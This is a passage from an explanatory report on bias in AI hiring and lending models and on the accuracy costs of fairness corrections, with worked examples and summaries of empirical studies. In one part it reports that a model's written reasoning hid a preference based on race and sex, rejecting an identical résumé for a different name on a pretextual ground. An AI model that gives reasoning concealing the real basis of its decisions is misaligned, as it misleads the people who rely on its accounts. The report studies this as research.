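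Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work under more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés from the information technology category of a public dataset and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a black or white man or woman. The models decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. Two explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. In a simple version of the test, the gaps were close to zero, and below 2 points in four open-weight models.

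The researchers then added details to the prompt that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning before answering. They returned when the researchers also told the models to select only the top 10% of candidates, though this test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

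Karvonen and Marks did not establish why the instructions stopped working. They suspected the diversity statements on Meta's page, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted them. Part of the explanation may be that the instructions never removed the preference, and high acceptance rates hid it in the simple test. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in that test, so few people were close to rejection. In the realistic test, they accepted 40% to 83%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes raises a 95% chance to only 97%, but it raises a 40% chance to 52%.

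The models' written reasoning did not reveal the preference either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's group, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One résumé was from a military IT specialist. The model called the applicant's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but counted the military background as a weakness and rejected the same résumé when the name was Todd Baker.

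Later studies mostly confirm that instructions are unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models in Japanese to ignore the applicant's name and sex. The advantage of female names fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a drop that could be due to chance. However, they tried only one wording of the instruction.

Telling a language model to ignore race and sex can also make individual decisions more arbitrary, even as it makes group averages more equal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared each answer with the same model's "blind" answer, given when the prompt contained no information about race or sex. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore this information reduced the average differences between groups but increased the average distance between its answers and the blind ones from 3.9 to 4.6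 in log-odds. Asking the model what it would have decided without the information increased the distance to 9.2.

Christian and Mazor had more success when they showed the model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to a redacted prompt. The model usually adopted that answer, and the remaining group differences were not significant. However, an employer who can redact the prompt properly could use the answer to that prompt directly.

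Some newer results are more encouraging. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups in a similar test with 111 résumés. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had small gaps or none, even without an anti-bias instruction. But their prompts did not describe the company's culture or limit how many applicants the model could accept, so these models might still fail the more realistic test.

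### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the correction doesn't depend on an instruction in each prompt. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 artificial examples, each pairing a stereotyped statement with a reply that applies a technique from social psychology, such as imagining a real person who defies the stereotype. They tested the models on stereotype benchmarks, which check, for instance, whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative.

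Raj and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone helped only modestly. Making the model revise its first answer with the same technique worked better, and combining the two was most reliable. The model lost little accuracy on reasoning tests. But they did not test paired applications, and a model that avoids stereotyped sentences may still favour one group when it screens résumés.

Fine-tuning may also be a source of the disparities. Developers fine-tune commercial models to be helpful and harmless, a process called alignment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that alignment increases the influence of these attributes on hiring decisions. Tamkin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model trained on examples meant to counter racism and sexism might learn to favour the affected groups in general, which could explain this finding.

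### Editing the internal representation

Karvonen and Marks propose editing the model's internal state instead. Each layer of a language model represents every token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. They ran artificial decision scenarios from the 2023 Anthropic study through each model and averaged the activations for each group. At each layer, they then calculated the direction that separates two groups:

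$$\tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}$$

Here r₊ and r₋ are the average activations for the two groups, such as white and black people, and σ is the standard deviation of each number in the list. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and u is the direction rescaled to length 1. The position of an activation v along this direction is the inner product ⟨v, u⟩. The midpoint between the groups is

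$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

and the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, (7, 1), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The two groups' average positions along u are 5 and 1, so the midpoint is 3. The activation's position is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, so the edit subtracts 2u to move it to the midpoint, which gives (5.8, −0.6). The part of the activation at right angles to u stays the same. The model applies one such correction for race and one for sex, at every token and in every layer. The formula is the same for all applicants, so the employer does not need to know anyone's group.

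In the realistic tests, the edit reduced the gaps in the four open models, usually to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also reduced the preference for applicants from historically black colleges, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios. In an earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) got their best results by averaging the representation of race. According to Karvonen and Marks, this work removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

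To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and compared how many applicants each model accepted.

| Model | MMLU score, before / after | Acceptance rate in the realistic test, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
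| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

The loss of accuracy on MMLU was small except for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this does not seem to fully explain the 13.5-point increase for Gemma-3 12B. The largest average gap they report for any model is 12 points. Closing a gap of that size by raising the worse-off group's rate would increase overall acceptance by 6 points, and closing gaps in both race and sex would increase it by at most 12. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would need a stricter selection rule after the edit. The edit's effect on hiring accuracy is also unknown, because MMLU does not test hiring and the résumés come with no record of who would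 have done the job well.

Customers who use a model through its developer's online service cannot make this edit. They also cannot tell from equal outcomes whether the model has stopped representing race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave an open model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of those with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically black names. The model's activations still encoded race, and its decisions changed when the researchers manipulated that information.

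### Carrying a correction over to other biases

There is some evidence that correcting bias on one attribute also reduces bias on others. When Raj and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on examples about gender, its measured bias on other attributes fell by up to 14.8%. The effect is modest and comes from stereotype benchmarks.

Results from decision tasks are less reassuring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that models favoured female and black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Claude 2 likewise favoured women and non-white people but disfavoured older people. The edit by Karvonen and Marks targets only the differences between black and white people and between men and women, and they did not test its effect on disparities involving age, disability or other ethnic groups.

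A model that treats groups equally in one task may not do so in another. Most recent models in the interview tests favoured women, whereas the models that estimated salaries in Keita and colleagues' study favoured men. The models and résumés also differed, so the task may not be the only reason for the contrasting results. Still, an employer who uses a model for both tasks should run paired tests on each, with separate pairs for every protected attribute.

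## Why a fairness constraint can cost accuracy, and when it does not

Tests of language models rarely include true outcomes, so they don't measure how much a correction reduces accuracy. For a classifier with recorded outcomes, a short calculation gives the loss. Equalized odds reduces the invented lender's accuracy by 3 percentage points and demographic parity reduces it by 6, and no method using the same inputs could avoid these losses. But the calculation assumes that the records are correct and that they represent the people the model will be used on. If either assumption is wrong, a constraint can make decisions more accurate.

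### One cut-off for everybody

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, consider a court that decides whether to detain defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining this defendant brings an average net benefit of p − c. If d is 1 for people the court detains and 0 for everyone else, the average benefit of a rule is

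$$u = E\big[d\,(p - c)\big]$$

This is highest when the court detains exactly the defendants whose p is above c. A defendant's group may help to estimate p, but the cut-off is the same for every group. The lender treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so its cut-off is 0.5.

A single cut-off usually produces different acceptance and error rates across groups, even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose half of group C has an 80% chance of repaying and the other half has a 10% chance, while everyone in group D has a 45% chance. Both groups have a base rate of 45%, but a cut-off of 50% accepts half of C and nobody in D.

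Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under demographic parity also uses cut-offs, but generally a different one for each group. If the court must detain the same share of every group, it does best to detain the riskiest people in each. The same holds if false positive rates must be equal. Suppose the court detains 100 people with a 10% risk and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. It could instead release the 100 and detain 225 of the riskier people. Each set includes 90 people who would not have offended, so the false positive rate would stay the same. The court would prevent 135 crimes instead of 10, and the 125 extra detentions would do less harm than the 125 extra crimes they prevent, because c is below 1.

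Separate cut-offs can harm people in every group. In an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), screening for diabetes is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5%. Risk exceeds that level for 76% of white patients, 88% of black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen about 85% of every group, a hospital would have to screen some white patients whose risk is too low to justify it and skip some patients in the other groups who would benefit.

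These calculations count only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out the long-term effects of a decision rule on society.

### The cost of each changed decision

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, calculate the loss from any constraint. If f* is the unconstrained decision about a person with features x, and f is the constrained one, the loss is

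$$E\big[(c - p(x))\,(f(x) - f^*(x))\big]$$

Each person whose decision changes under a fairness constraint adds to the loss by the distance between their probability and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, each change raises the expected number of errors by twice this distance. For example, accepting an applicant who has a 60% chance of repaying is wrong 40% of the time and refusing is wrong 60% of the time, so switching to refusal adds 0.2 expected errors.

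| Change to the lender's decisions | People affected | Extra errors per person | Extra errors | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse A's middle band (60% would repay) | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 3 points |
| Accept half of B's middle band (30% would repay) | 150 | 0.4 | 60 | 3 points |

Equalized odds requires only the change in A, while demographic parity requires both changes. Relabelling reduced accuracy more because the retrained model accepted all of B's middle band, which added 120 errors instead of 60.

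Changing decisions close to the cut-off reduces accuracy the least, so the best constrained rule changes them first. Each further cut of the same size in the disparity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Menon and Williamson prove this for differences in rates, but their proof does not cover the impact ratio. They also show that part of the accuracy-fairness frontier, the best accuracy attainable at each level of disparity, is flat, because a limit that the unconstrained model already meets does not reduce accuracy. The lender, for instance, could promise a gap of at most 45 points without changing any decisions. The flat part tends to be longer when the features that predict the outcome are only weakly related to group membership.

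If the model cannot see the group, the best rule under demographic parity adjusts the cut-off for each person. It accepts an applicant when

$$p(x) - c > \lambda\,\big(g(x) - \bar c\big)$$

where g(x) is the probability that someone with these features belongs to the advantaged group, λ is the strength of the constraint and c̄ is a constant that depends on the disparity measure. An applicant whose features suggest membership of A therefore faces a higher cut-off than one whose features suggest B. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the best rule still adjusts the cut-off person by person when there are several protected attributes.

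### A lower bound on errors under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any model that satisfies demographic parity must obey

$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \ge |p_A - p_B|$$

where Err is a group's error rate and p its base rate. The proof is mostly counting. If 600 people in a group of 1,000 would repay and the lender grants 400 loans, it must refuse at least 200 repayers. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate. Under demographic parity both groups have the same acceptance rate, and the distances from any one number to 0.60 and to 0.30 add up to at least 0.30.

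The lender's best rule under demographic parity has error rates of 28% in A and 25% in B, for a sum of 0.53, well above the bound of 0.30. Even the unconstrained model has error rates of 22% and 19%, for a sum of 0.41, so the bound does not explain the lender's loss of 6 points. The bound matters more for accurate models. A lender with perfect foresight could reduce the sum to 0.30 by accepting the same share of both groups, anywhere from 30% to 60%.

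One or both groups must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 15% here. The overall error rate can still be low if that group is small. Suppose B made up 5% of applicants and the lender with perfect foresight accepted 60% of each group. It would make no mistakes in A and be wrong about 30% of B, but its overall error rate would be only 1.5%.

### What better predictions change

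A perfect predictor makes no errors in any group, so it satisfies equalized odds without losing accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes an alternative, accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates across groups. A perfect predictor satisfies this too, but it accepts each group at its base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

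As predictions improve, one constraint can therefore reduce accuracy more while the other reduces it less. Suppose the lender had a more predictive score that put 80% of repayers in the high band, 15% in the middle and 5% in the low, and the reverse for defaulters.

| Lender's score | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, equalized odds | Accuracy, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bands | 79.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
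| Sharper bands | 89.8% | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| Perfect foresight | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |

As the lender's predictions improve, the accuracy lost to equalized odds falls from 3 points to 1.5 and then to zero. The accuracy lost to demographic parity rises from 6 points to 8 and then to 15, because the lender has to overrule increasingly reliable predictions. Better predictions still make the lender more accurate under either constraint.

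Under equalized odds, the lender gains most by improving predictions for the group it predicts worst. When the bands separated B's applicants less well, equalized odds lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 66.5%. Making B's score as good as A's adds 5 points to accuracy without the constraint and 10 points with it. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a related proposal by Dutta and colleagues, who attribute the trade-off to how well the features separate positives from negatives within each group and recommend collecting more features. More training cases can also help, since a real lender has to estimate its probabilities from a sample.

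### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with recorded outcomes. Now suppose that B's applicants are exactly like A's, but a loan officer recorded half of B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates are again 60% for A and 30% for B. Only 45% of B's high band are recorded as repaying, so the unconstrained model refuses everyone in B.

| Rule | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
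|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: high and middle bands in A, nobody in B | 74% | 59% |
| Equal opportunity: high band in both groups | 69% | 72% |
| Truly best: high and middle bands in both groups | 66% | 78% |

Equal opportunity appears to lower accuracy by 5 points when measured against the records, but it actually raises accuracy by 13 points. A developer who tested the models on held-out records would choose the worst of the three rules, because the test data contain the same errors as the training data.

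Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that an equal opportunity constraint can fully recover the rule that is truly best. In their model, this rule accepts the same share of two groups, A and B, and has the same error rate in both. Some of B's positives, chosen at random, are then missing from the training data or mislabelled as negatives. The positives that remain are a random sample of B's true positives, so any rule has the same true positive rate on the faulty data as on correct data. The best rule therefore still satisfies equal opportunity. Under the constraint, a rule that refuses everyone in B also has to refuse everyone in A, which causes too many errors if A is large.

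In the example, the two groups are the same size, so the constraint recovers only part of the lost accuracy. If A had more than twice as many applicants as B, the benefit of accepting A's middle band would outweigh the apparent errors from accepting B's, and the constrained model would find the truly best rule. Blum and Stangl give a similar condition. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than 25% of the time, equal opportunity recovers that rule however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies from person to person.

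Equalized odds does not have this property when labels are wrong, because B's mislabelled repayers look like false positives. On the faulty records, the truly best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 40% in A and 61% in B, so equalized odds excludes it. The rule still satisfies demographic parity, because it accepts both groups at the same rate and changing labels does not change how many people it accepts. Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity fails too therefore seems too strong for wrong labels. Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the truly best rule.

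Reweighting can do better than a constraint. Blum and Stangl increase the weight of B's recorded positives until B has the same ratio of positives to negatives as A. For the lender the weight is 3.5, and the retrained model accepts the high and middle bands in both groups. The method can fail if the data have two faults that cancel out. Suppose a quarter of B would repay, but the records mislabel half of these repayers and omit two thirds of the defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is still a quarter, the same as in A, so the method leaves the weights unchanged. Even a rule that accepts exactly the people who would repay then makes as many errors on B's records as refusing everyone in B, because half of those it accepts are recorded as defaulters. Training could therefore select either rule.

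In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan found that a fairness constraint could improve accuracy when the training labels were biased. They treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as true, added artificial label errors that depended on the protected attribute, and tested the models on a subsample with equal base rates. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when scored against the altered labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the original ones, and their advantage grew with the number of errors. When the researchers left the base rates unequal, the constraint reduced accuracy when label errors were few and improved it only once they were common.

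### When people are missing from the training data

A constraint can also help when the labels are right but one group is under-represented. Suppose an unconstrained model has an error rate of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and a constrained model has 18% in both. The unconstrained model's overall error rate is 12% if the majority makes up 90% of the population, but 20% if the groups are equally large. The two models have the same overall error rate when the majority's share is 60%.

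Maity and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data, using the reductions method with a tight and a loose limit on equalized odds. They divided defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white, then built a target population in which the groups were equally large but the overall share of reoffenders was unchanged. Over 100 random splits, the tightly constrained model was right on average 65.2% of the time on this target, compared with 63.4% for the loosely constrained one. On data like the training data, the tightly constrained model was less accurate, at 66.0% compared with 66.8%. The target was artificial, and rebalancing the groups did not correct any errors in the labels.

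Maity and colleagues' theory shows that imposing a fairness constraint on a badly skewed sample can make a model less accurate on the target population, even if the best rule for that population satisfies the constraint. For equalized odds, they can guarantee recovery of that rule if the overall share of positives is the same in the training and target populations and only the mix of groups among positives and among negatives differs. They also assume that each model's error rates for positives and negatives within each group carry over to the target.

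The problem is harder when people's outcomes affect whether they appear in the data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, suspect this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its data drew heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens.

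Suppose the lender's original table comes from a credit bureau that records every default in B but only two in seven of the loans B's borrowers repaid. Restoring the missing loans raises B's repayment rate to 60%, with rates of 90% in the high band, 60% in the middle and 20% in the low, the same as in A. The best rule then accepts the high and middle bands in both groups, or 70% of each. In the bureau's incomplete records, however, this rule appears to accept 70% of A and 55% of B.

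Favier and colleagues prove that a truly fair model can show such a gap in biased data, so forcing the gap to zero would overcorrect. Wick and colleagues observed this overcorrection in simulations. When positives from the protected group were missing from the training data, reweighing and a training penalty both produced models that favoured that group. A penalty calculated on unlabelled people from the full population avoided this bias.

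The rule with the highest true accuracy satisfies equal opportunity in the bureau's records, but training with that constraint produces this rule only if A's records outnumber B's by more than two to one. If the two groups have equal numbers of records, the constrained model refuses everyone in the middle band in both groups, which lowers true accuracy in A from 78% to 72% and leaves it at 72% in B.

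### What the records cannot settle

The bureau's records would look the same whether B's repayment rate really was 30% or repaid loans are missing, so no test on the records can distinguish the two cases. If the records are complete, equalized odds lowers accuracy by 3 points and demographic parity lowers it by 6. If repaid loans are missing, the most accurate rule satisfies both constraints. Favier and colleagues point out more generally that correcting for bias amounts to choosing a different threshold for each group, and that many choices fit the same data unless the developer makes further assumptions.

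The data rule out the possibility that A and B really repay equally often and that the gap comes from labels that are wrong at random within each group. In B's high band, 72% of applicants are recorded as repaying, so at least 72% of B's true repayers must have the right label. Since 30% of B are recorded as repaying, its true rate can be at most 0.30/0.72, or 42%. In A's low band, 80% are recorded as defaulting, and the same reasoning puts A's true repayment rate at 50% or more, so the two rates cannot be equal. Missing records are harder to exclude as an explanation, because Favier and colleagues prove that some pattern of omissions can always explain a difference in base rates.

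These tests assume that errors and omissions depend only on a person's group and outcome. If a prejudiced loan officer mislabels mostly borderline applicants, the calculation above no longer applies.

Blum and Stangl's recovery result also depends on equal true base rates. They defend this assumption for some alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. It would be much harder to defend for a disease that is actually more common in one group. Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to judge whether the paper's assumptions fit a particular dataset.

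A developer can simulate the consequences of a suspected bias. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) does this for Blum and Stangl's result by deleting positive cases from a minority group and training with equalized odds. To find out whether the bias is real, the lender needs evidence from outside its records. It could check the bank statements of a random sample of past borrowers in both groups for repaid loans that the bureau missed.

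## Measured accuracy costs and who bears them

Depending on the data, a fairness constraint can lower accuracy by several percentage points, leave it unchanged or raise it. Researchers have compared models trained on real records with and without fairness corrections. Some found frequent accuracy losses and others almost none.

### How often corrections reduce accuracy

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is one of the largest comparisons. It tested 17 methods, including reweighing, feature repair, learned representations, adversarial debiasing, reject-option classification and Fair-SMOTE, on five public datasets, among them Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data. The researchers used seven types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and corrected for one protected attribute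 at a time, which gave 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times with different random splits into training and test data, and compared the averages with those of uncorrected models.

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations, and predictive performance fell significantly in 53% on average across 11 measures. Chen and colleagues also measured four disparities: the gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates and overall error rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. On average, a disparity shrank significantly in only 46% of the combinations. In 25% of cases, a correction made both the disparity and the predictive performance worse.

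These shares measure how often accuracy fell, but not by how much. Chen and colleagues call a drop large if it is at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. Their test sets for the Adult data contain about 13,600 people, so with an accuracy of 85%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 percentage points. A drop of a quarter of a point could count as large. On the German data, with 300 test cases, a drop would have to be about 2 points to count as large.

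Chen and colleagues also tested methods on measures they do not aim to improve. For the invented lender, equalized odds removes the gaps in true and false positive rates, but it widens the gap in overall error rates from 3 points to 9, because A's error rate rises to 28% while B's stays at 19%. In the study, the gap in error rates shrank in only 24% of the combinations, compared with 59% for the gap in acceptance rates. Reject-option classification worsened both accuracy and the acceptance gap in 1.3% of cases when it was tuned to equalise acceptance rates, and in 32% when it was tuned to equalise true and false positive rates.

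Corrections were judged worth the lost accuracy by comparing them with a deliberately crude benchmark, which takes an uncorrected model and replaces a random share of its decisions with the most common outcome. For the lender, that outcome is default, so the replaced decisions become refusals. Replacing two thirds of its decisions would narrow the gap in acceptance rates from 45 points to 15, but accuracy would fall to 63%. Refusing A's middle band also narrows the gap to 15 points, with an accuracy of 76.5%.

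Reweighing did best against this benchmark. In 77% of cases, it either improved both fairness and performance or reduced the disparity with less loss of performance than the benchmark. One version of calibrated equalized odds did so in only 13%. Learned representations reduced disparities most often, in 71% of scenarios, but caused a large drop in performance in 89%. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training cases and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together, most often gave the best trade-off, but did so in only 30% of scenarios.

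### Comparing methods on equal terms

A comparison of methods can mislead if they start from different models. Suppose a new training method gives the lender an accuracy of 88.3% under equalized odds, while group thresholds on the original bands give 76.5%. The gap of almost 12 points may come from a better score, such as the sharper bands in the earlier example, which would help any method.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, remove this confusion with a step they call unprocessing. They keep the new model's scores, drop the fairness constraint and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. For the lender, this gives 89.8% accuracy, which shows how good the underlying scores are. Setting group thresholds on the same scores to satisfy equalized odds gives 88.3%, the same as the new method achieved, so the new method's whole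 advantage came from its scores.

Comparing the accuracy of different methods is also misleading when they leave different disparities. Pre-processing and in-processing methods usually leave some gap in error rates, whereas researchers typically applied post-processing to make error rates exactly equal. The lender's accuracy is 76.5% under exact equalized odds and 77.5% when a 10-point gap is allowed, so a method that left a 10-point gap would gain a point of accuracy just by being less strict. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that finds the best group thresholds for any allowed gap, which lets them compare methods at the same remaining gap.

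The researchers trained 11,000 models, 1,000 for each of 11 tests. Ten tests used five tasks from the American Community Survey, such as predicting income or employment, with each task run once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh used a survey of medical care. In each test, they combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods where the software allowed it, and tried 50 random settings for each combination. They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, set a separate score threshold for each group at every tolerated level of disparity, and measured the results on new data.

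In all 11 tests, these thresholds matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. Of the other methods, the reductions method and FairGBM did best, and learned representations and the correlation remover did poorly. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready. The reductions method took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

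In three of the five main census tests, the most accurate model used a fairness method. Two of these models were boosted trees trained on data altered by the correlation remover, and the third came from grid search. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in such cases the fairness method helped by producing a more accurate score. Hardt co-invented the method that won the comparison, which might suggest bias, but Cruz led the development of FairGBM, one of the methods it beat.

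The evidence for this finding is strongest on large tabular datasets. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that group thresholds are near-optimal if the score is near-optimal, and boosted trees probably come close to that on census records. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they studied only equalized odds. Their results on the medical survey of about 49,000 records were much less precise than those on the census data. Group thresholds also require knowing each applicant's group, which an institution may be unable or forbidden to use.

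Woodworth and colleagues (2017), whom Cruz and Hardt cite, constructed cases in which post-processing is not the best solution. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model may use only one of two features to predict repayment, the groups are equally large, and half of each group would repay. The first feature is right for 95% of group A but no better than chance in group B, so its overall accuracy is 72.5%. The second is right for 70% of each group and equally accurate for repayers and defaulters.

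A model trained without the constraint uses the first feature. Applying equalized odds afterwards means the lender's predictions can be no more accurate for A than for B, and overall accuracy falls to 50%. A model trained with the constraint uses the second feature and is 70% accurate. A model that could use both features would avoid the problem, because it could predict well in A and reasonably well in B. Cruz and Hardt found no case like the lender's among their 11,000 models.

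### When the cost is negligible

Public programmes often cannot help everyone who needs it, so they use a model to pick the people at highest risk. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such tasks in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose's housing inspectors could not visit all 4,500 properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth task used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose to pick 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded.

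Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome, and disparity as the ratio between groups' true positive rates. The uncorrected models reached white people in need about 50% more often than non-white people in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250%. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the true positive rates without changing the number of places. When they tested these thresholds on data from a later period, disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four tasks.

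This is probably partly because the programmes select so few people. The accuracy lost in a correction depends on how much the people who lose a place differ in risk from the people who gain one. If the Kansas programme moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 50% risk to people with a 45% risk, it loses 2.5 correct selections, or half a point of precision. Swapping loans between the lender's two middle bands, where 60% and 30% would repay, loses six times as many correct selections per person. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with more places, and where a model predicts much less well for one group than for another. They offer these explanations as hypotheses and did not test them fully.

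In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), the same three researchers compared several corrections on four policy problems: deleting the protected attribute, six ways of resampling the training data, a training constraint, separate models for each group, and separate decision thresholds for each group. Only the group thresholds consistently removed the disparities. This agrees with Cruz and Hardt's result, although the training constraint was at a disadvantage because it was not designed for selecting a fixed number of people.

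### Recent results in credit and medicine

Credit studies often report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and one point of AUC is 0.01. The invented lender's bands have an AUC of 0.825 within each group.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) uses 20,000 applications to a Southern European online lender where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The impact ratio compares a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants.

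| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, uncorrected | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |

Alcarva's abstract does not state which model the reweighing result belongs to. The wording suggests the neural network, in which case the impact ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.85. If it was the logistic regression, the ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.85. Either way, reweighing raised the ratio above the four-fifths benchmark with a small loss of AUC.

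Changing a model's thresholds can reduce its accuracy without changing its AUC, because AUC depends only on how the score ranks people. If the invented lender refuses A's middle band, accuracy falls by 3 points while the AUC of its score stays the same.

Results in medicine vary more. In *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025) found that a different method worked best for each of three tasks. Adversarial debiasing improved fairness by 95% in breast cancer diagnosis without reducing accuracy, reweighing improved it by 41% in stroke prediction, and reject-option classification improved it by almost 50% in detecting Alzheimer's disease. In many other cases, improving fairness reduced accuracy. Combining methods from several stages did not consistently help.

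### Why the results differ

Studies disagree most sharply about post-processing. Cruz and Hardt found that no other method beat it, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, equalized-odds post-processing was among the methods that most often reduced performance. The two studies used different versions. Chen and colleagues' version randomly changes finished yes-or-no decisions, while Cruz and Hardt's sets thresholds on the scores. For the invented lender, randomly changing decisions gives an accuracy of 69.2%, and setting thresholds gives 76.5%.

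How much a correction appears to reduce accuracy also depends on the baseline. Alcarva's model with adversarial debiasing had a lower AUC than the uncorrected neural network, but a higher AUC and a higher impact ratio than the uncorrected logistic regression. A bank that currently uses logistic regression could therefore improve on both measures by switching to the debiased model, although it would gain less AUC than by switching to the uncorrected neural network.

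Tuning also affects the measured accuracy cost. Chen and colleagues trained their three conventional types of model with the software's default settings, whereas Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for each combination. Even with this tuning, some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary boosted trees did. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one reason may be the extra computation these methods use, which would give them an advantage unrelated to fairness.

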